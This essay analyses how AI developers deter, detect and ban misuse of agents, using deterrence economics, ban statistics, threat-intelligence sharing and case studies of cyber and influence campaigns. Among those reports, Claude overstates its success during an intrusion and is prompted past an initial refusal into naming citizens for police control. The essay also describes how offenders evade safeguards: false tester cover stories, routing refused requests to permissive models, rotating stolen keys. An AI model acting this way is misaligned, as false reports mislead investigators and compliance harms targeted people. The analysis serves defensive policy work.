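The threat of a ban might also deter people from trying in the first place. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed deterrence through the probability that the authorities catch and convict an offender, the size of the punishment and its form. In a simple version of this model, an offender who is indifferent to risk and keeps the proceeds goes ahead if

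g > p × f

where g is the expected gain, p is the probability of punishment and f is what the punishment costs the offender.

Suppose a thief expects to make $10,000 from a stolen database, and a replacement account costs $20. Even if the developer always bans the thief afterwards, the expected punishment is only $20. If the account is instead registered in the thief's real name, and there is a 5% chance of a prosecution that would cost them $400,000 in fines and lost earnings, the expected punishment is $20,000, twice what they expect to make. A deposit that the developer keeps after confirmed misuse could also deter the thief, but it would have to exceed $10,000 even if detection were certain, and few honest customers would pay that much.

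The threat of a ban is therefore a stronger deterrent for established customers than for anonymous criminals. The thief loses $20, whereas a security company with verified access might lose contracts along with its agent.

Prosecution is probably rare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including emergency requests, when the company had more than 900 million weekly users. The comparison is crude, because one request may cover several accounts and the police may have other evidence. Still, most anonymous offenders have little reason to expect prosecution, especially those who spy for their own government.

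In Becker's original model, people who enjoy risk respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, though this doesn't hold in every later version. For them, and for anyone a court can't reach, faster detection may deter more than a harsher penalty. A ban that comes before the agent has copied the database deprives the thief of the $10,000, which matters far more to them than the $20.

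### The uptime calculation

An offender who returns after every ban alternates between using an account until the developer stops them and waiting for the next one. If D is the detection delay and R is the time the offender needs to return, the share of time in which they are active, or uptime, is

uptime = D / (D + R)

If detection takes 21 days, about as long as attackers used the stolen key mentioned earlier, and the offender needs one day to return, uptime is 21 of every 22 days, or about 95%. If detection takes ten minutes, uptime falls to 10 of every 1,450 minutes, or about 0.7%.

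| Detection delay | Return in 1 hour | Return in 1 day | Return in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 96% | 50% | 3% |
| 21 days | 99.8% | 95% | 41% |

Uptime depends only on the ratio of detection time (D) to return time (R), so a developer can reduce it by detecting misuse faster or by slowing the offender's return. Either detecting misuse within a day or making the offender need 21 days to return can bring uptime down from 95% to 50%. To hold uptime at 10%, a developer that detects misuse in ten minutes has to keep the offender out for only 90 minutes, while one that takes 21 days has to keep them out for 189 days.

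Faster detection also makes each hour of misuse more expensive. If an account costs c dollars and its misuse is detected after D hours, an hour of use costs c/D dollars. At $20 an account, an hour costs the offender about 4 cents when detection takes 21 days and $120 when it takes ten minutes. An identity check that made accounts ten times as expensive would raise the hourly cost as much as detecting misuse ten times faster.

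Published cases suggest that offenders can return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operators returned within days, and within weeks they were using subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, so they had alternatives even when a ban kept them off Claude.

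The formula assumes that the offender uses one account at a time. Spare accounts can reduce R to almost zero, and an offender who runs many accounts in parallel needs only one to survive. If 20 accounts each had an uptime of 4% and the developer detected them independently, at least one would be active about 56% of the time. This gives the developer a strong reason to remove linked accounts together.

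A ban can also make the next detection faster. After a fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, Anthropic expected him to try again and built detectors for the habits it had observed. If such detectors cut detection time from 21 days to one, an offender who needs a day to return would have a working account 50% of the time instead of 95%.

An offender with low uptime can still do a lot of harm. If a detector takes ten minutes to stop an account, a thief who needs five minutes to copy a database can finish in time, but a spy who needs months of access cannot.

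### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

Bans work worst when the offender uses a stolen key, because the activity appears under the owner's name and a ban cuts off the victim's access. The software company whose cloud credentials and API key were stolen would lose its own agent during the intrusion, when it might need the agent to find out what the thief had done.

Cancelling the key is fairer, but it may not keep the offender out for long. Anthropic describes criminals who infected victims' computers with software that kept collecting new login sessions even after the victims' accounts were reset. In such cases, the owner has to clean the computer as well as replace the key.

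A thief with a supply of keys can also return almost immediately after one is cancelled, so R in the formula is close to zero. Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who replace each key when its allowance runs out. A cancelled key costs the offender only the price of the next one. D may be longer than usual, because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's legitimate ones.

Unauthorised resellers open accounts under false names, or buy stolen ones, and pass on requests from customers whom the developer can't identify. Anthropic found one such account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. If the developer bans the account, the reseller can move everyone to another one, and the customer behind the misuse may notice only a short interruption.

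Some of these customers are victims themselves. One reseller advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole its customers' Anthropic login details. Other people may not know that they are using Claude, in which case the threat of losing a Claude account can't deter them. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought Kimi was answering.

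Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little because a new account replaces each banned one, as Anthropic observed in its February report on distillation. Even a mass ban may not be enough. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network. It has also made Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. In Becker's terms, this lowers the gain from the offence instead of raising the punishment.

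### Identity checks

An identity check can delay a banned user's return and attach a name to the account. Developers use such checks selectively. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities, as part of routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic may also require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as apparent reselling of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. OpenAI uses identity checks mainly for verified access, with stricter requirements for more permissive models.

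As with verified access, Anthropic asks for a photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and it doesn't accept scans or digital driving licences. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An honest user can fail the check because of a blurry photo or an expired document, so the system allows several attempts and staff can review the case afterwards.

These checks require users to give up some privacy. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users nevertheless worried about where their data would end up.

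A passed identity check shows that a real person took part, but someone else may use the account. Anthropic describes a criminal group that stockpiled verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also took over sessions that other people had verified honestly. These frauds targeted other services, but a developer of agents would face the same problem. Each spare verified account lets a banned offender return immediately, and a prosecutor who traces the name on the account will find somebody else.

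Even a genuine identity tells a developer little about a first-time offender's intentions. It is mainly useful after a ban, when the developer can recognise the same person if they apply again. To do this, the developer or its partner must keep some record of the people it has banned, which further reduces privacy.

These checks make more sense for people who ask for dangerous capabilities, or whose accounts show reliable signs of fraud, than for every customer. If a check took five minutes, verifying ten million customers would take them more than 800,000 hours, and nearly all of them would be innocent. In *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on Becker's essay, Fleury (2019) explains more generally that because fighting crime is itself costly, the total loss to society is lowest at some level of crime above zero.

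### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported in January for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
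|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, up from 1,700 in the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them.

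Software must make most of these decisions, because the latest total amounts to about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, while people audit the software and decide borderline cases. Automatic bans are easier to justify for fake accounts opened in bulk, where registration data can provide strong evidence, than for one suspicious run by an agent.

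The totals show little about how well enforcement works against misuse of agents. They count accounts, so one reseller with 20,000 accounts could add as much to the total as 20,000 separate people. They also combine different offences, including attempts to use Claude from an unsupported country. The study of cyber misuse described earlier included 832 accounts over a full year, a number equal to less than 0.01% of the bans in the latest half-year. The rise in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection, more customers or larger networks of fake accounts.

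The totals also leave out how long each offender was active before the ban and how soon they came back, both of which the uptime calculation needs. A developer that banned the same offender each time he returned would report more bans than one that banned him once and kept him out.

Companies' ban totals are also difficult to compare because they cover different violations. OpenAI's 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT accounts terminated for content that broke the law or OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's total also includes accounts banned for other violations, such as signing up from a location that isn't allowed.

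The number of wrongful bans is equally uncertain. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but most banned users never appealed. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably far lower, since people who run fake accounts in bulk have less reason to appeal than innocent customers do. But the reversals leave out innocent customers who never appealed and any whose appeals reviewers wrongly rejected.

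Individual complaints are hard to verify because the developer usually doesn't publish its side. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber of more than three years describes losing an account and more than 15 agents used in daily business in July 2026, without a clear explanation. According to the title, OpenAI rejected the appeal. The post shows what a customer can lose, but not whether the ban was wrong. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude, which are also weak evidence about who was at fault.

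The appeal process matters more as customers hand more of their work to agents. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, and most can still export their data, though the company may limit the export depending on the violation. Members of a suspended organisation can request a review even if their own accounts are in good standing. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal, and a business whose agents run every night could lose far more during that wait than an anonymous thief loses from a permanent ban. When the evidence is uncertain, a developer could suspend the account and ban it only after the customer has had a chance to reply, since a suspension stops a thief as quickly as a ban does.

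## Sharing threat intelligence between developers and governments

A ban covers only one developer's models. A criminal who loses a Claude account can open one with another company the same day, and that company doesn't know what Anthropic found. If three developers each need 21 days to detect the misuse, someone who uses their models one after another can work for 63 days. If the first developer's warning lets the other two detect it within a day each, the total falls to 23 days. Such warnings are part of threat intelligence, which is information about who misuses systems, their methods and the infrastructure they use.

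### Movement between providers

Offenders often use several companies' models even before any company has banned them. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio whose dating apps used different models for different tasks. Claude played more than 4,700 invented partners in two weeks, a second company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to chat, and an image model made the profile pictures. In any one conversation, Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

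Others look for the weakest safeguards. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The covert virology platform described earlier switched models automatically. Before releasing a new version, its operators tested that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Strict safeguards at one developer may therefore push some misuse to developers with weaker ones, and those developers then most need to be warned.

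Companies also see different stages of the same operation. Anthropic may see someone writing propaganda but can't follow it after publication, which is when a social network first sees it. OpenAI concludes more generally that no "single lab will have the full picture."

### What a warning contains and how long it lasts

| What is shared | Example | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|
| Network indicators | The address of a server the offender uses | The offender rents another server |
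| File indicators | A digital fingerprint of a malicious program | The offender rebuilds the program |
| Behaviour patterns | Requests that always follow the same template | The offender changes working habits |
| Identities | A name, a company or a payment card | Real names last for years, false ones as long as the account |
| Detection rules | Examples for training a classifier | New methods of misuse |
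| Warnings to victims | News of a stolen key | The thief finishes, or the owner cancels the key |

Technical indicators, such as server addresses and program fingerprints, become outdated fastest. In September 2026 Anthropic published the address of a server that the dating-app studio had used in April. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious programs, and rebuild any that were recognised until they were no longer detected. By the time other companies installed a fingerprint of one of these programs, the fingerprint could be useless.

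An operator's habits are harder to change than their accounts. A fake-news operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts used software that requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic listed this request format as an indicator of the operation. Another company could look for the same format even if it had never seen any of the accounts.

Warnings to victims are the most urgent kind of threat intelligence to share. After one intruder found a way to steal keys from an AI vendor, another campaign used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A warning on the first day might have protected most of them, whereas a public report months later could only help them recover.

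A lead can be useful without proving guilt. The hypothetical monitor described at the start was right about only one flag in fifty, because only one run in 10,000 was criminal. Suppose a shared indicator picks out a group of accounts in which one run in 100 is criminal. The same monitor would then be right about roughly two thirds of its flags in that group. The gain depends on how specific the indicator is. The address of a commercial VPN, a service that hides its customers' locations, could pick out thousands of innocent people.

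### Public reports and private tips

Public reports are better for teaching defenders about methods than for stopping a particular offender. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some of its cases were about nine months old by publication. Reports from different companies can still complement one another. In July 2026 Microsoft described a technique for attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later reported that the Russian espionage group had used it while running much of its operation with Claude. Google has published its own findings on distillation.

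Companies privately share details that are sensitive or quickly go out of date. Anthropic's investigators get some of their leads from intelligence partners, and OpenAI checks suspicious activity against trusted intelligence sources to find known offenders and compromised accounts.

The clearest published case of a useful tip between AI developers comes from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic investigated and found an account that asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political tweets, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. It removed the account and the organisation behind it. The operation was small and had reached no real audience, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the tip took to arrive or to lead to a ban. A tip from outside the industry, from the research project All Eyes On Wagner, helped Anthropic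 find a Russian operation that fed propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Sharing threat intelligence does not always keep an offender out. The operators of the virology platform returned to Claude within days of their ban, even though Anthropic had also notified the affected AI developers and government authorities.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum provides a standing channel for such exchanges. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

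- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The voluntary agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to. Its definitions also cover everyday misuse of agents unevenly. They include a thief who jailbreaks an agent or uses a stolen key, but may not include a fraudster who pays for an account and gets help with requests that look harmless, because nobody has broken into the model and the harm is not large in scale.

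According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. These materials can improve every member's classifiers, and they stay useful for longer than a server address does. But the update does not name any offender that a member stopped through the channel. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers, which would leave fewer companies outside the exchange for an offender to move to.

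Distillation is one area where members are known to share information about particular adversaries. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect it. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a strong motive, since American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in annual profit. When a developer warns a rival about an ordinary fraudster, it does the work and takes the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to the rival and the fraudster's victims, so developers will probably share less of that information than would be best for the public.

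### What governments can add

Governments can arrest offenders, impose sanctions and use intelligence that no company has. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a government agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early test results. These briefings can be informal, which makes them easy to arrange but lets the developer choose what to reveal.

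To make the exchange faster and two-way, OpenAI proposed in April 2026 that the American government set up a real-time hub where AI developers, cloud companies and others could share information about threats and put urgent protections in place. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had proposed a similar body, an information-sharing and analysis centre, partly to deal with distillation. A hub would help most with stolen keys and active intrusions, where a warning can lose its value within hours.

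### The gap in ATT&CK

Companies can act on one another's warnings faster if they use the same terms. Many security teams describe intrusions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers attack techniques and groups them by purpose. T1003, for example, stands for taking stored login details from an operating system. A developer can put that number in a warning, and the recipient can look up the technique and search its own records for signs of it.

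In their study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observed actions to the catalogue. But as of June 2026, the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous offenders, who had an AI link the stages of an attack, decide where to go next and carry out the steps on its own.

The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk offenders, and several low-risk offenders used more. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, mainly because an agent ran so much of the attack. Anthropic designed the score and made the AI's contribution one of its components, so the contrast partly reflects that choice. Even so, a company that received only the list of technique numbers could not tell that the intruder was able to work at an agent's speed.

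Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing the changes with MITRE. Developers may find these categories easier to use than victims do, because a developer can see in the trajectory that an agent chose the next target, while a victim sees the resulting commands and may have to guess who or what sent them.

### Competition law, privacy and secrecy

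Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and a joint refusal to serve certain customers can violate it. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies are unsure how much they may share under antitrust guidelines and would welcome clearer ones. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to set the scope of its information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

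Privacy law makes users' real names harder to share than server addresses, although the names stay useful for much longer. A developer may also have little evidence to share. Under the scanning systems that Anthropic and OpenAI built for confidential customers, the developer learns that an alert occurred but cannot read the transcript that triggered it.

Commercial secrecy also hinders sharing, because a detailed warning can reveal how a developer's detectors work, who its customers are and how its safeguards failed. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and keeps exchanges confidential.

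Wrongful bans also do more harm when developers copy them. Suppose five developers each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000, independently. A customer of all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing at least one account, but almost no chance of losing them all. If every developer copies the others' bans, the same customer has about a 0.5% chance of losing all five. A successful appeal to the first developer would not restore the other four accounts unless that developer also sent the others a correction.

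Developers can avoid most of this harm by treating a tip as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya. They can also withhold identifying details, as Anthropic did in its report on biological misuse. It left out the researchers' institutions and countries because it did not claim that they intended harm and thought identifying them could put them at risk.

Publishing findings also informs offenders, who can change a server or template once they read that a company has recognised it. Anthropic therefore makes only part of some findings public. It published the domains of the dating-app network, but privately gave Apple and Google the details of the app-store accounts and how the apps had passed review.

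### Open-weight models

Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer, even if they share intelligence with each other. They receive no prompts, have no account to ban and cannot withdraw copies that people already have. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so restriction fails too.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the system already in use.

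How much this matters depends on how capable such models are. OpenAI expects the leading American developers to keep their advantage in cyber capability only for a while, because techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. It also warns that criminals can do real harm with mid-range models.

Distillation may shorten that advantage. Most models from Chinese developers are open-weight, as Hindustan Times notes. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and points out that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Anthropic competes with these developers, but if it is right, catching distillation early is one of the few ways closed developers can slow the spread of capabilities they cannot monitor.

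Bans also become less effective as open-weight models improve. A ban still greatly hinders an offender who needs the strongest model, but others can switch to a free model with little inconvenience. When they do, the developer may lose more than the offender, because it can no longer see what that person is planning. Victims and security companies can still share the traces an intruder leaves on a network, whichever model the intruder used, but those traces appear only after the attack has begun.

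## What recorded misuse campaigns show

Anthropic has described a few misuse campaigns in enough detail to compare how far the offenders got before the company stopped them. It numbers offenders with the prefix GTG, short for Generative Threat Group. GTG-1002 is the Chinese state-sponsored group whose espionage Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes. Anthropic's September 2026 report adds three more:

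- GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation
- GTG-50014, a set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it
- GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) who attacked European political parties and related organisations

| Campaign | What the agents did | Known duration | Damage before the ban | How Anthropic noticed |
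|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations | Start not given | A handful of confirmed intrusions | Sustained activity triggered detection |
| GTG-20006 | Much of the work, from phishing to sorting stolen files | Not given | Hundreds of gigabytes taken, with more than 20 organisations targeted | Not given |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Nearly all of the work in one breach | About three weeks on one stolen key | More than a terabyte from one victim alone | Not given |
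| GTG-50029 | Reconnaissance, code review and checking of findings | A month on stolen keys | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | Not given |

### The damage before the bans

In all four campaigns, the offenders had broken into several organisations before Anthropic banned the accounts. The hacktivist's damage may be the hardest to undo. They took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and combined what they stole with older stolen data in a search service on the dark web. Anyone who found the service could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name, and banning the hacktivist's account can't remove that information.

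The timing of some attacks suggests that faster detection would have prevented much of the harm. In the three-hour cloud intrusion described earlier, a ShinyHunters affiliate started with one stolen token and went through the victim's internal data stores only after gaining full control. Stopping the agent in the second hour would probably have protected the data, although the affiliate would still have had the token.

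In another breach, agents took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. These tokens let the holder act as a user who has already signed in. At a steady pace, the agents would have collected about one set a minute, so a monitor that stopped them after half an hour would have limited the loss to about 30 sets. A reviewer who stopped them after 24 hours would have been too late for about 1,500 sets but would still have prevented the theft of almost a third of the total.

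The agents in GTG-1002 also worked for long enough that someone could have reacted. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, they worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's attention. Extracting the contents of a database took them two to six hours. In August 2026, OpenAI set limits for its own staff of 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for a decision. Both steps would have fitted within most of these periods.

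In the longer campaigns, the attackers harmed one victim after another. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already breached. The hacktivist broke into a new organisation about every two days. At that rate, the hacktivist would have entered only three or four if Anthropic had cut off the keys after a week.

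Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier campaign at a similar pace, in which a criminal used Claude Code to extort money from victims, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. In response, Anthropic started building a classifier for this kind of attack. The hacktivist's campaign in spring 2026 shows that, even after Anthropic had seen a similar campaign, one person could still attack organisations for a month. It doesn't prove that the classifier failed, because it was a different kind of operation and its requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners.

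All these damage figures are rough. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its success during GTG-1002, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied on the agent's own account would have counted too many intrusions. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, and evidence suggests that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could have kept spying after the bans.

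Anthropic uses the word "disrupted" for the end of a case, but this does not always mean that the harm has stopped. For example, it applies the word to the Malian surveillance platform, which kept running after the ban.

### How developers noticed

GTG-1002 is the only one of the four campaigns for which Anthropic explains the detection. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests at several operations per second, faster than any person could type them.

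Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so the detection delay is unknown. It is also unclear whether the monitor would have detected a more patient group. The hacktivist operated for a month using a tool that rotated stolen keys, so that each owner's normal traffic hid the misuse.

Anthropic discloses more about how it found influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Of the nine in its September report, it found seven through its own detectors and investigations and two through the tips from OpenAI and All Eyes On Wagner described earlier. In at least those two cases, someone else noticed the operation before Anthropic's monitoring had led to a ban.

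A restriction can also give investigators their first clue to a misuse campaign. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but its investigators looked further and found the covert virology platform that later returned within days of its ban. If no one had reviewed the blocked request, the block would have denied the platform only one answer, and Anthropic would not have learned about the platform's dozens of other users.

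Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on misuse of Gemini, which gives Google a wider view than most developers have. It describes an attacker who had a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a software flaw for which no repair exists yet. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it has identified, and planned to use it widely. Google says its early discovery may have prevented the attack. If so, this is a rare case in which detection came before most of the harm, but it was finding the exploit that helped, and closing an account might not have been enough.

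### Whether a restriction would have worked sooner

Blocking individual requests would probably have hindered all four campaigns. Each included break-ins or bulk data theft, which Anthropic's current rules for Opus and Sonnet block by default. In the October 2026 test of Opus 5.5, the default safeguards stopped all 50 simulated attacks at the first prompt. Real intruders would try harder to get past the safeguards than the testers did, but even a partial block at the start could have prevented more harm than a ban three weeks later.

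GTG-1002 probably happened before Anthropic introduced these blocks. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described them as already introduced on Anthropic's most capable models. In its September report, Anthropic says that the later campaigns used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not which versions or which safeguards they had. It is therefore unclear whether offenders got past the new blocks or used models without them.

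Verified access would have tested GTG-1002's cover story of working for a security company, which anyone can tell an agent. Under its present programme, Anthropic would ask a testing firm for evidence before granting it Red Team Access. A government could still set up such a firm or steal a real one's account, but that would take more effort than lying in a prompt.

Blocking harmful requests is more useful than checking identity when the offender has a stolen key, because the key carries its owner's verified status. A classifier that blocks attempted break-ins will block them whoever holds the key, unless the owner has permission for that work.

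Limits on autonomy would have helped less than the description of the agents' work suggests. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate matters. An agent that works alone makes an attack faster and cheaper, but in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. The people behind GTG-1002 already approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and the use of stolen passwords, so a human-approval rule would have required only what they were already doing. A cap on unattended work might have hindered the hacktivist more, who could hardly have managed 42 targets by hand.

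Some of the harmful work also looked like ordinary programming. The hacktivist's search service needed a database, a ranking system and software tests, as any search engine does. A developer would have had reason to refuse only if they knew what data the service would hold.

Refusals had mixed results in the recorded cases. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian offender who was building malware and fake login pages. It refused less consistently when the offender spread the work over smaller sessions. In another case, Claude first refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese police work. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

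Restrictions worked better in the case of a researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, who was planning experiments with a dangerous bird flu virus. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so all of it was done with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among the weakest models that Anthropic offered. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical. Although the company was judging its own safeguards, the case shows that a restriction can reduce the help available before anyone has identified the user, which a ban cannot do.

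It also left the researcher free to continue with a weaker model. A restriction can stop a campaign only if it covers every model capable of the work, including older models and those from other companies.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. From these reports, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

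The refusal withheld help with one campaign, but OpenAI learned about many others from the status reports. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first suspicious request, it might never have seen those reports. This supports watching some offenders a little longer before banning them, but only where the delay does not expose new victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the operator used more than one AI model, which limited what the refusal could achieve.

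### The 832 banned accounts

The study of 832 banned accounts described earlier covers far more offenders than the case reports, but it is also a selected sample. Guru and colleagues investigated more accounts and kept only those with enough detail to identify the offender's techniques.

They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the offender posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They chose addition over multiplication so that a dangerous case would still score highly if one component was missing. For example, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and gives little indication of whether an attack would succeed.

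The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. In a sample of this size, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it might reflect a change in which offenders Anthropic caught.

If the real mix of offenders stayed the same all year, accounts at medium risk or above would have to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts, to produce the rise. That is a big change, but Anthropic had reason to look harder for these offenders. It began building new detectors after the extortion case it reported in August 2025, and improved its cyber classifiers after discovering GTG-1002 in mid-September, around the midpoint of the study.

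Guru and colleagues also found a shift in what offenders asked for. Searches for user accounts inside victims' systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the building of attack tools fell by 12%. This could reflect a real move from preparation to live attacks, but the data come from the same selected accounts, so they can't rule out the other explanation. More dangerous use probably grew, but the study doesn't establish how fast.

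Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the offenders used Claude Code. This would suggest that agents attract misuse only if the share were much lower among honest customers doing similar technical work, and the study gives no such comparison. Agents also leave a detailed record of commands and results, so accounts that used them were more likely to have the detail the study required. Within the sample, people who used only the chat interface or only the API had about the same risk scores as those who used agentic coding tools.

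The number of techniques an offender used was only weakly correlated with the offender's risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, even though scores rose.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement, which means going from one system to others inside a victim's network, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. A monitor should probably give more weight to one such step than to a long list of common techniques.

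Like GTG-1002's maximum score, this result is partly circular, because an offender whose agent is already inside a victim's network tends to score highly on the model's contribution and on impact. Lateral movement appeared in only 6.5% of the accounts, so a monitor that flagged only lateral movement would miss nearly all the others, including those of people still preparing an attack.

### Which campaigns get into a report

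Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has identified. A campaign appears in a developer's report only if the developer notices it, learns enough to describe it and decides to disclose it.

Published case studies favour long campaigns, because an offender who works for a month gives the monitor more chances to notice and investigators more to write about than one whom a classifier stops at the first prompt. The three weeks and the month in the table may therefore be longer than usual for misuse that Anthropic catches. Leaving out campaigns that nobody has caught, some of which may still be running, biases the figures in the opposite direction, so neither is a reliable average for the uptime calculation.

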